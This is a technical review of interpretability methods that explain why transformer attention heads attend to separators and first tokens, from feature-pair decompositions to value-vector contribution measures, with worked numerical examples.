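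The same two features can also have opposite effects in different heads. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, a "yellow" feature on the query side and a "banana" feature on the key side raise the score in some heads and lower it in others. A "red" query feature reverses these effects. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

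Kamath and colleagues also found terms like the 1.8 in the table. In the heads for "Aunt Mary Sue", the query-side bias interacts with name features, which suggests a general tendency to attend to names. In a multiple-choice question, the bias interacts with a feature for correct answers, and features for a multiple-choice context add to the effect. These are individual cases, and they didn't count how often such a term favours punctuation.

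The expansion is exact only if it includes the error terms, which can hide what researchers are looking for. In the multiple-choice example, they hid how the model recognises the correct answer in the first place. The model also rescales each vector before the head uses it, so the contribution of one feature depends on all the others. Kamath and colleagues handle this by treating the scaling as linear around the actual vectors. Their method gives the terms for every key, but they have to search by hand for the ones that lower a competing key's score.

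### Feature scores without any text

With a dictionary of features, one can calculate how any two would interact without running the model. Liu and Deng did this for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). They passed each feature's direction through the next layer's query and key matrices and took the dot product for every pair of features. They then applied a softmax to each row of the resulting matrix, as if every feature were a token.

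Two kinds of specialised feature occur at every depth in all three models. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten features in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention of each of the ten features that attend to it most.

To check the results on real text, Liu and Deng removed such features one at a time and compared the change in attention with the change from removing an ordinary feature of similar length at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed attention more by a median factor of 43 to 2,161, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the median factor was 9 to 37. The calculation therefore identifies features that influence attention, even though it does not use the text.

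This method is less suited to explaining why separators get attention. The scores cover pairs of features and leave out the autoencoder's bias, so a preference that comes from the query-side bias wouldn't appear. The method also rescales each feature by itself, whereas the model rescales all of a token's features together. Finally, the simulated softmax compares single features, while the softmax on a real text compares tokens with many features each.

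In Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores before the softmax are negative in almost every layer. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so a negative average doesn't mean that the features repel attention.

The features that influence attention most may also be hard to name. In both Gemma models, features tied to a recognisable group of output tokens had lower attention scores in most layers than features without such a link. In Llama's early layers, features tied to a recognisable group of input tokens had higher scores than those without one.

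### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The query-key matrix itself supplies another set of parts. Each component of its singular value decomposition has one direction $u_k$ for the query side, one direction $v_k$ for the key side and a strength $\sigma_k$. The logit then becomes

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so the score from a head with 64-number vectors splits into at most 64 terms instead of thousands. The method needs no autoencoder. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that a few of these directions carry signals between GPT-2's heads, and that the signals affect how the heads compute attention.

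Franco and Crovella turned this into a procedure for a single pair. They take the smallest set of components whose terms add up to the pair's relative attention. Because a token's vector is the sum of what all earlier parts of the model have added to it, they can trace these terms back to particular heads and layers. They tested the procedure mainly on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John".

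The procedure also partly explains attention sinks. Franco and Crovella found "control signals" that cause heads to attend to a sink. These signals are in the key token's vector in GPT-2 and in the query token's vector in Gemma-2 2B, so the two models may produce the same stripe in different ways. A signal in the query token can be present for only some tokens, as the no-op account requires.

Singular vectors are defined by the algebra and must be at right angles to one another, so it isn't obvious why they should correspond to anything meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this using a small artificial model whose features they knew. They trained a head to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors pointed in the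 directions of these two features.

They also proved that the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the two match after a correction for how the features are correlated. In the artificial model, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75 when the unevenness was close to the highest they estimated for GPT-2.

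Nobody knows the true features in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms account for most of a pair's relative attention, as they should if the singular vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, one to four components were typically enough for the heads that help identify the indirect object. This number fell during training, and the largest terms often came from components with small singular values.

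This count can make the decomposition look simpler than it is, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total, and some of the remaining terms may be negative. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1, so the count is one even though all four terms matter. A second measure uses the sizes of all the terms, so it is better evidence. It also showed increasing sparsity during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors. But the result comes from heads chosen for their role in a task about names, and many heads that attend mainly to separators may work differently.

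### Contrastive covariances

A more targeted method starts from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect query and key vectors that match in this feature and others that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. (This is Andrew Lee, not the Lee of the energy field.) They then subtract the average products:

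$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in which queries and keys encode the feature. In an artificial task with two known variables, the method recovered the number of dimensions of each when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the variables overlapped and the method failed to separate them.

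In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues applied this method to heads that pick out the fruits, animals or vehicles in a list. The method found one direction for each category. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the subspace spanned by five such directions moved much of the attention from one token to the other, while swapping them in a random subspace of the same size moved much less. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

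The method may partly explain why each category has a single direction. If the query vectors hardly vary between prompts that ask for fruit, $\Delta C$ is close to the outer product of the average query vector and the difference between two average keys, which always has only one direction on each side.

The same reasoning shows what the method would give for separators. Suppose one took full stops and commas as the "match" keys, words as the others, and the same mixture of query tokens for both. If the queries were independent of the keys, the result would be

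$$\Delta C = \bar q\,(\bar k_{\text{separator}} - \bar k_{\text{word}})^{\top}$$

This isolates the average query token's preference for separators (the stripe). To find out whether verbs, for example, have an additional preference, one would have to repeat the calculation for verbs alone and compare the results.

Lee and colleagues also split individual logits. Their prompts list objects in boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and end with a question about which box holds one of them. A head can find the right box by the order in which the objects appeared or by the object itself. Order takes up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity takes up nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box.

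Lee and colleagues projected the query vector onto these two spaces to split each logit into a part due to order, a part due to identity, and a remainder. In their example, the first two parts don't explain the whole score. The spaces can also overlap, and the overlap counts toward whichever space is projected out first. The shares therefore depend on an arbitrary choice, although Lee and colleagues based theirs on order having fewer dimensions.

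### Parameter subcomponents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's weights instead of its vectors. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each respond to one direction and write to one direction. Training chooses the subcomponents so that any given input needs only a few of them. The output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, even the combination that changes it most.

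Applied to the query and key matrices, this again gives a sum over pairs:

$$z_{ij} \propto \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot V_{Q,c})\;\big(U_{Q,c}^{\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}\big)\;(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the query token and the key token activate their subcomponents, and the middle factor measures how strongly the two subcomponents interact in this head. $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. Many current models encode position this way, so the same two features can raise a score at one distance and lower it at another. A singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ without the rotation omits this effect of distance.

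The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is small, with 67 million parameters and four layers. The layer they studied most closely has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, so each head's logit has only 720 terms at a given distance. Several of the key subcomponents distinguish token types or positions:

| Key subcomponent | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| 119 | Punctuation, spaces, brackets, newlines and similar tokens |
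| 290 | Newlines and end-of-text markers |
| 485 | Words such as "there" and "it" that often come before "is" |
| 315, 357, 121 | Mostly the first few tokens of a text |

This is the most direct evidence here that a model has a separate mechanism for recognising delimiters. It also suggests that the model treats being a delimiter and being near the start as different properties, which attention shares often combine. However, a subcomponent's activity doesn't show that the heads attend to these tokens, because subcomponent 119 could raise or lower their scores, depending on the query subcomponents it interacts with.

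The strongest interaction, between query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, has little to do with token type. The query subcomponent is needed for 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent for nearly all, so together they act much like a pair of biases, raising scores at short distances. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Most subcomponents span several heads, so an explanation of one head's score may describe only part of a layer-wide mechanism.

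When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed more subcomponents in their decomposition, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which learn sparse features in a similar way to autoencoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, because features split into narrower ones. For the same head, a list of the strongest feature pairs could therefore contain one "delimiter" entry with a small dictionary and separate entries for commas, brackets and full stops with a large one.

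### A model retrained to use fewer pairs

All these methods take a model's attention as it is, with many token pairs contributing to each result. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to use fewer pairs. They gave every pair a gate that is either open or closed and multiplied the attention weight by it. Training then closed as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to a target. GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its pairs open, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

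They then examined the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which ends with an opening quotation mark. To find out how features for "large" lead to the prediction "small", they calculated how much of the effect passes through each attention pair. Five key-query pairs in late layers carry 80% of it. In all five, the key token is "large" and the query token is the last token of the prompt. In the original model, the same share passes through more than forty heads.

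The query token here is a punctuation mark, and the heads use it to collect information from a content word. According to Draye and colleagues, the query vectors depend mainly on features for bracketed tokens at the last position. Their examples of these features are mostly words inside quotation marks. The key vectors depend on features for "large" and for opposites. But for one head, the five features they list as activating the query concern size and opposition, not brackets, so the role of the bracket features may vary between heads.

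Their results agree only partly with Anthropic's analysis of a similar prompt in French, although they regard the two as consistent. In that analysis, Kamath and colleagues found that features for "opposite" act on the query side. When they suppressed these features, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted synonyms of "small" instead of its opposite. In the retrained GPT-2, such features act at least partly through the key.

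Retraining also reduced attention to the first token, leaving it close to zero from layer 5 on, as the no-op account predicts for heads with gates. But the remaining weights are not rescaled, so the first token could still take up most of the softmax's weight behind a closed gate and keep the head's output small.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after retraining on two tasks and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. For individual token pairs, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The original model may therefore map "large" to "small" mostly through other pairs.

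## Encoders and translation models: what separators pass on

Explaining why a comma gets a high score doesn't show what the comma adds to the head's output. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers studying BERT and translation models developed two ways of adjusting attention weights to account for the value vectors. The 2026 contribution weights extend one of these methods by also including direction.

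### Weighting by the length of the value vector

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each key token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore rank key tokens by the length of the vector that each one adds:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector with the output matrix already applied, as in "Rain fell." With "fell" as the query token, the measure reverses the position of the full stop:

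| Key token | Weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 0.24 | 4 | 0.98 | 76% |
| "fell" | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 14% |
| Full stop | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 10% |

The full stop has the highest weight but the smallest product. However, the measure ignores direction. The value vector of "fell" is almost at right angles to the output, so it supplies only about 3% of the output along the output's direction, not 14%.

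Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base with 992 of the Wikipedia texts that Clark and colleagues had used. By weight, they found the familiar peaks for separators. By weighted length, [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas generally contributed little. They show this in curves for each layer and also report how weight and length are related:

| Key token | Share of token pairs | Rank correlation of weight and length |
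|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| [SEP] | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| Full stops and commas | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| All others | 89.2% | −0.06 |

The more attention [SEP] gets, the shorter its value vector tends to be. But a negative correlation doesn't prove that the shorter vector cancels out the higher weight. If the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the length falls from 1 to 0.9, the correlation is −1, yet the product rises from 0.10 to 0.81. The curves of weighted lengths are therefore better evidence. The correlation of −0.25 for full stops and commas is also weak enough that, in many pairs, a comma could have both a high weight and a value vector of ordinary length.

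The small gradients left the case for the no-op account incomplete, and the finding that the value vector of [SEP] is often short supplies the missing evidence.

The short vectors come mostly from the heads themselves. The standard deviation of vector lengths is 12% of the mean when the vectors enter a layer, and 22% after a head applies its value and output matrices. Frequent words also tend to have shorter value vectors. The rank correlation between length and frequency rank (1 for the most frequent word) is 0.75, and it is still 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. For attention weights, the correlation with frequency rank is only 0.06. The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent tokens, so their short vectors may be part of this wider pattern, but they differ from other frequent words in also getting high attention weights.

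### Removing the weights that cancel out

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tried to find the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output at all. Let $a$ be one query token's row of weights over $n$ key tokens, and let the rows of the matrix $V$ be their value vectors, each with $d_v$ numbers. The output is $aV$. If there is a non-zero row $u$ with $uV = 0$, then

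$$(a + u)V = aV$$

and the changed weights give exactly the same output. Such a $u$ always exists when $n > d_v$, because more than $d_v$ vectors with $d_v$ numbers each can't all be independent. The number of independent choices for $u$ is $n - \text{rank}(V)$, which is at least $n - d_v$. BERT-base has $d_v = 64$, so with 128 tokens there are at least 64 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

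Attention weights must also be positive and add up to one. To keep the sum at one, the entries of $u$ must add up to zero, which leaves one fewer dimension for $u$. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. With 66 or more tokens, infinitely many sets of valid weights therefore give the same output.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head's query-key step must be able to produce the alternative weights. This rules out most of them, so the weights aren't arbitrary. If the keys stay the same, a query vector of 64 numbers can produce at most a 64-dimensional family of rows of weights, while the possible rows for 128 tokens have 127 dimensions.

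Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as $a$ minus its projection onto the space of rows $u$ with $uV = 0$. It has the smallest sum of squares of any row that gives the same output as $a$.

"Rain fell." has three tokens and value vectors of two numbers, (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0.2, 0), so there must be a part to remove. One solution is $u = (0.05, 0, -1)$, since 0.05 × 4 − 0.2 = 0, and all others are multiples of it. The projection of the weights onto $u$ is

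$$\frac{a \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u = \frac{0.012 - 0.665}{1.0025}\,u \approx -0.65\,u \approx (-0.03,\ 0,\ 0.65)$$

Subtracting this from the weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 leaves 0.28, 0.09 and 0.01. The output is still (1.11, 0.18), but the full stop has lost nearly all its weight and the weights now sum to 0.38.

In BERT, this correction removes the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak for punctuation in the last layers. On average, effective attention is still higher for full stops and commas than for [CLS] and [SEP].

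The correction depends on the length of the text in a way that the weighted lengths don't. With 64 tokens or fewer, the value vectors are normally linearly independent, so the correction removes nothing, however short the value vector of [SEP] is. The same happens in the example if the value vectors have a third number that is 0 for the two words and 0.01 for the full stop. The full stop then keeps its whole weight of 0.67, although its contribution has hardly changed.

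Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the correction on BERT models fine-tuned for five tasks. They sorted the attention maps into the same five types as Kovaleva and colleagues. In four tasks, the share of maps with vertical stripes fell from 28–36% to 5–14%. In the fifth, SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

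When [CLS] was the query token in the last layer, [SEP] lost its dominance except in SST-2. Punctuation also lost weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. [CLS] kept about as much attention as before, and this was also true when other words were the query tokens.

The result for [CLS] conflicts with the weighted lengths, which show [CLS] contributing little, and with an example from Brunner and colleagues in which attention to [CLS] disappeared. The difference may arise because Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned models. These models compute their answer from the vector at [CLS], so that vector may carry more information than it does in the pre-trained BERT used in the other two studies.

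Some of these figures may be unreliable because many of the texts are short. In the development set of MRPC, one of the five tasks, on paraphrase, Brunner and colleagues count 26 to 92 tokens per example, with an average of 58. Many of these texts are short enough that effective and ordinary attention should be identical, yet the share of vertical maps in MRPC fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. The difference may come from padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts to the same length. If the value matrix includes them, the correction can move weight from [SEP] to filler tokens that had no weight before.

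### Which token did the head read?

Effective attention is a poor guide to which token the head selected. If the full stop had the same value vector as "Rain", the correction would give both the average of their weights, 0.45 each, regardless of which one matched the query. This makes no difference to the output, because the two are interchangeable, but it removes the evidence needed to explain why the head attended to the full stop.

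Effective weights can be negative, although a head can't subtract a value vector. With value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), attention weights of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20 become effective weights of −0.15, 0.55 and 0.40. Brunner and colleagues think the signs may contain useful information. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) considers it a defect that effective weights may not form a probability distribution, and proposes "efficient" attention weights that add up to one again. But these are another of the many rows of weights that give the same output, and only the original row came from the head's own queries and keys.

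Weighted lengths avoid this problem because they keep a separate term for each token. In "Rain fell.", the full stop adds 0.13 to the first number of the output. Weighted lengths attribute this 0.13 to the full stop, while effective attention attributes almost all of it to "Rain".

### End tokens in translation

Unlike BERT's attention, a translation model's attention can be compared with human alignments, in which people mark which words in two sentences correspond. A translation model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. In the decoder's cross-attention, the query tokens come from the translation and the key tokens from the source. For each translated word, one can check whether the source token with the highest attention score is one that people aligned with it.

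Kobayashi and colleagues did this for German–English models, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) later did it for the same kind of model in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. The table gives error rates for the best layer, averaged over five trained models. A decoder reads one word of the translation and predicts the next, so either word can be matched with the source token.

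| Ranking of source tokens | Error for the word read | Error for the word predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 29.8% | 47.7% |
| Weighted lengths | 25.0% | 41.4% |
| Weights, ignoring the end token and final punctuation | 23.5% | 39.3% |

Weighted lengths match the human alignments better than the plain weights. Ignoring the last tokens of the source sentence works at least as well, so reducing these tokens' scores probably accounts for much of the gain from weighted lengths.

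Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the reason in the value vectors. In four of the five models, the end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length. In the fifth, the final punctuation mark played this role. The five models differed only in their random seeds, so the role seems to go to some token that is nearly always present, and the type of that token depends partly on chance. Counting attention by token type would show high attention to special tokens in four models and to punctuation in the fifth, even though the mechanism is the same.

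The decoder adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that represents the translation so far. If most of the attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the output adds little information about the source sentence, and the model predicts the next word mainly from the words already in the translation. In one example, the model relies on "ladies" to predict "gentlemen".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured, for each part of speech, how many translated words give more than half of their attention to the last tokens of the source. The share is 49% for prepositions and similar words, 34% for particles, 24% for nouns, 12% for verbs, 9% for determiners and under 5% for auxiliary verbs. They conclude that function words are more likely to do this, but determiners and auxiliaries are function words, and both rank below nouns. How much a word depends on the preceding words fits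 the figures better than whether it is a function word or a content word. A preposition, for example, can often be predicted from the verb before it, as "by" can from "begin".

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured this for whole layers. They split the result of each cross-attention step into a contribution from each source token and one from the decoder's own vector. The decoder's own vector contributed more when the end token got more attention, a correlation that was high in almost every layer and highest in the last ones. They take this as proof that the model uses the end token to skip the source.

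The correlation is weaker evidence than that because the contributions add up to one, so the decoder's share must rise whenever the source contributes less. When the end token's value vector is nearly zero, this arithmetic alone produces some correlation. From the second layer on, the decoder's vector also contains information that earlier cross-attention took from the source, so it doesn't represent only the translation. A more direct test would block attention to the end token and check whether the predictions then depend more on the source.

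### Adding the residual connection

BERT also adds each token's old vector to the attention output through a residual connection. For token $i$, this strengthens only the pair of $i$ with itself, so the ranking of all other key tokens stays the same.

The layer normalisation that follows subtracts from each contribution the average of its own numbers, divides all contributions by a common factor, and multiplies each dimension by a learned number. The first and third steps can change the order of the contributions, but the division can't.

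In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculate how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They add up the other tokens' contributions, take the length of the sum, and divide it by that length plus the length of the token's own contribution.

| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
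| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| With the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| With residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In "Rain fell.", other tokens supply 91% of what "fell" receives when measured by attention weight, and 86% when measured by the length of the weighted vectors. If the old vector of "fell" is (0, 5), adding it reduces the other tokens' share to 18%. The strongest pair is then "fell" with itself, and shifting attention between "Rain" and the full stop has a much smaller relative effect on the new vector.

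Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers could replace many heads' attention with an even spread with little loss in performance. But the small share that a token takes from other tokens in each layer can add up. If a token keeps 81.2% of its own information in each of 12 layers, about 8% is left at the end. This is a rough estimate, because what comes from other tokens may include some of the original token's information. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues found about 10% with a gradient-based method.

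The share from context also varies with the query token. In BERT-base, frequent words take in relatively more from other tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and the share from context. The correlation is stronger in BERT-large but disappears or reverses in smaller versions. Full stops and commas are very frequent, so they may well take in a lot of context in BERT-base, even though they pass on little relative to their attention weights.

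### What feed-forward blocks change

After attention, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. The vector already mixes contributions from many tokens, so although the block can't connect new pairs of tokens, it can strengthen some contributions and suppress others. For example, a unit that passes on positive sums and blocks negative ones outputs nothing if it receives 1.0 from "Rain" and −1.2 from the full stop. Without the full stop, it would output 1.0. The effect of a contribution therefore depends on the other contributions as well as on its own length.

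In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients to divide the output of feed-forward blocks among the contributing tokens. They then ranked all token pairs by contribution and compared the rankings before and after the feed-forward step. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.79 in BERT-base and 0.85 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.73 in BERT-base and 0.62 in GPT-2.

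The pairs that gained most were often pieces of one word or parts of one name. Frequent co-occurrence doesn't fully explain this, because the correlation with it was only 0.06 to 0.14.

Later steps undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward step is more than twice as long as the step's output. The next normalisation also shrinks the few dimensions in which that output is largest. When the researchers left out the 1% of dimensions that normalisation scales down most, the measured change in ranking (one minus the correlation) was less than half as large for BERT (0.09, down from 0.21) and almost disappeared for GPT-2 (0.02, down from 0.15).

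These results can't simply be combined with the weighted lengths from 2020, because the 2020 measure includes the bias $b_V$ in every token's value vector, while the 2023 measure sets it aside as a constant. If the value vector of [SEP] is zero with the bias included, the part without the bias must equal $-b_V$. The same [SEP] could then seem to contribute nothing by the 2020 measure and a good deal by the 2023 measure. The 2023 study also used linguistic relations, not token types, to classify the pairs that gained most, so it leaves open whether feed-forward blocks strengthen or weaken what separators contribute.

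## Llama-3.1-8B: signed contributions and the first token

The length of a weighted value vector measures how much a token adds, but not whether it strengthens the output or works against it. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight measures both. They used it mainly to study Llama-3.1-8B, in which the first token gets 71% of the attention on average. They conclude that this token actively suppresses information, whereas the no-op account holds that it merely absorbs attention the heads have no use for.

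### Deriving the contribution weight

A head's output is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $o_i$ and dividing by its squared length gives

$$1 = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, v_j \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \sum_j c_{ij}$$

Each term is the contribution of one key token, so the contributions to an output sum to one. Because a dot product equals two lengths times a cosine, each term is also the product of weight, relative length and alignment.

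Suppose a query token gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, whose value vector is (−0.1, 0.1), and 0.1 to a word with the value vector (2, 0). The output is (0.11, 0.09).

| Key token | Weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution | Share of weighted lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 39% |
| Word | 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 61% |

By weighted length, the first token supplies more than a third of what the head adds. By contribution, it takes 9% away.

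A token with a small contribution can still have a large effect on the output. Setting the first token's value vector to zero would change the output from (0.11, 0.09) to (0.2, 0), making it 41% longer and rotating it by 39°. A contribution includes only the part of a vector that lies along the output. The parts at right angles to the output cancel out across tokens, but they no longer cancel when one token is removed.

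Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, in which $o_i$ is the sum of all the heads' outputs. The contributions then sum to one over all heads and key tokens together. By this measure, the first token contributes 14% to the layer outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. That is a fifth of its share of attention, but it is positive, so on average the first token supports the output. (The figures for a 3B model match those for the 8B model to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

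### Removing tokens

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contributions identify the tokens that matter by ranking tokens on four measures: the attention weight, the weighted length, the weighted length divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution. For each token, they averaged each measure over all query tokens that can attend to it. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. If a measure is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it little.

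The tests covered Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranking tokens by contribution worked best for every model and removal rate, and including direction brought the largest improvement. The results on FineWeb-Edu were similar, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B. Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on MMLU, BoolQ, Winogrande and LAMBADA with the lowest-ranked tokens removed. Ranking by contribution let the model keep its original accuracy at higher removal rates.

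The ranking uses absolute values, so a contribution of −0.3 counts as much as one of 0.3. The tests therefore support including direction in the measure, but they don't show that negative contributions do anything different from positive ones.

The main results also exclude sinks from removal, which Cunningham and Cirone identified as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the start marker. When they allowed sinks to be removed too, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing the tokens with the highest contributions did more gradual damage. They take this as evidence that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens.

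By the paper's criterion, a measure should give its highest ranks to the tokens whose removal does the most damage. The result therefore counts against contributions, which rank sinks low even though the models depend on them. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked tokens, because most of the measures gave some of its sinks low scores. Contributions thus seem to be the best of the four measures for ordinary tokens, but they underrate sinks.

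### How much the attention weight explains

Cunningham and Cirone then tested how well each factor predicts the contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear regression to each factor and each product of two factors. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in contributions that the regression explains on FineWeb-Edu. (The product of all three factors would explain everything, by definition.)

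| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, weight and alignment together nearly determine the contribution. One likely reason is that their value vectors have similar lengths within a head, as *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports for Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. When one regression covers both the first token and later tokens, weight and length explain more (0.489) than weight and alignment (0.305), probably because the first token's value vector is much shorter than the others.

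From the 0.079, Cunningham and Cirone conclude that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. But a low $R^2$ only shows that the contribution isn't proportional to the weight. In the two-token example, changing nothing but the weight moves the contribution from −0.05 to 1.21:

| Weight on the first token | Output | Length of output | Contribution of the first token |
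|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (0.950, 0.050) | 0.951 | −0.05 |
| 0.90 | (0.110, 0.090) | 0.142 | −0.09 |
| 0.95 | (0.005, 0.095) | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 0.97 | (−0.037, 0.097) | 0.104 | 1.21 |
| 1.00 | (−0.100, 0.100) | 0.141 | 1.00 |

As the weight on the first token rises, the head's output turns towards that token's value vector, so the cosine and the relative length change too. The effect should be weaker in the regression, which uses the whole layer's output, because a single head changes that output less.

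### The case for suppression

In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of later tokens have an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2, so they share a direction. A head that gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens therefore adds to its output in that direction. Cunningham and Cirone call this semantic drift. The first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with the others, so attending to it reduces the drift.

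Mudarisov and colleagues found much the same in five models. The median length of the first token's value vector was 5% to 30% of the typical length in the same head, and its cosine similarity with the other tokens' value vectors was about −0.1 to −0.2. They also interpret this as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op.

A rough calculation shows that the subtraction can matter only in heads that already give the first token nearly all their attention. Suppose the later tokens' value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many of them. Their average then has a length of about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them, its component along the average is −0.045. With 91% of the attention on the first token, its contribution along the average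 is 0.91 × −0.045, which cancels the later tokens' 0.09 × 0.45. With 50%, it cancels only a tenth of the later tokens' contribution.

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the first token's value vector has a function by gradually shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This is evidence against a purely passive sink, but it doesn't show that the part of the vector opposing the average caused the rise. In the calculation above, the part at right angles to the average has a length of 0.09, twice that of the opposing part, and shrinking the vector shrinks both. Removing only the opposing part would be a better test.

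Cunningham and Cirone also give the right-angled part a role, which is to keep weak outputs away from the shared direction. That part could also be a useful constant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value vector as a shared bias that attention adds to every token's output. It reports that turning head outputs towards this vector, without changing their length, consistently improved performance. That is hard to explain if the vector only cancels drift.

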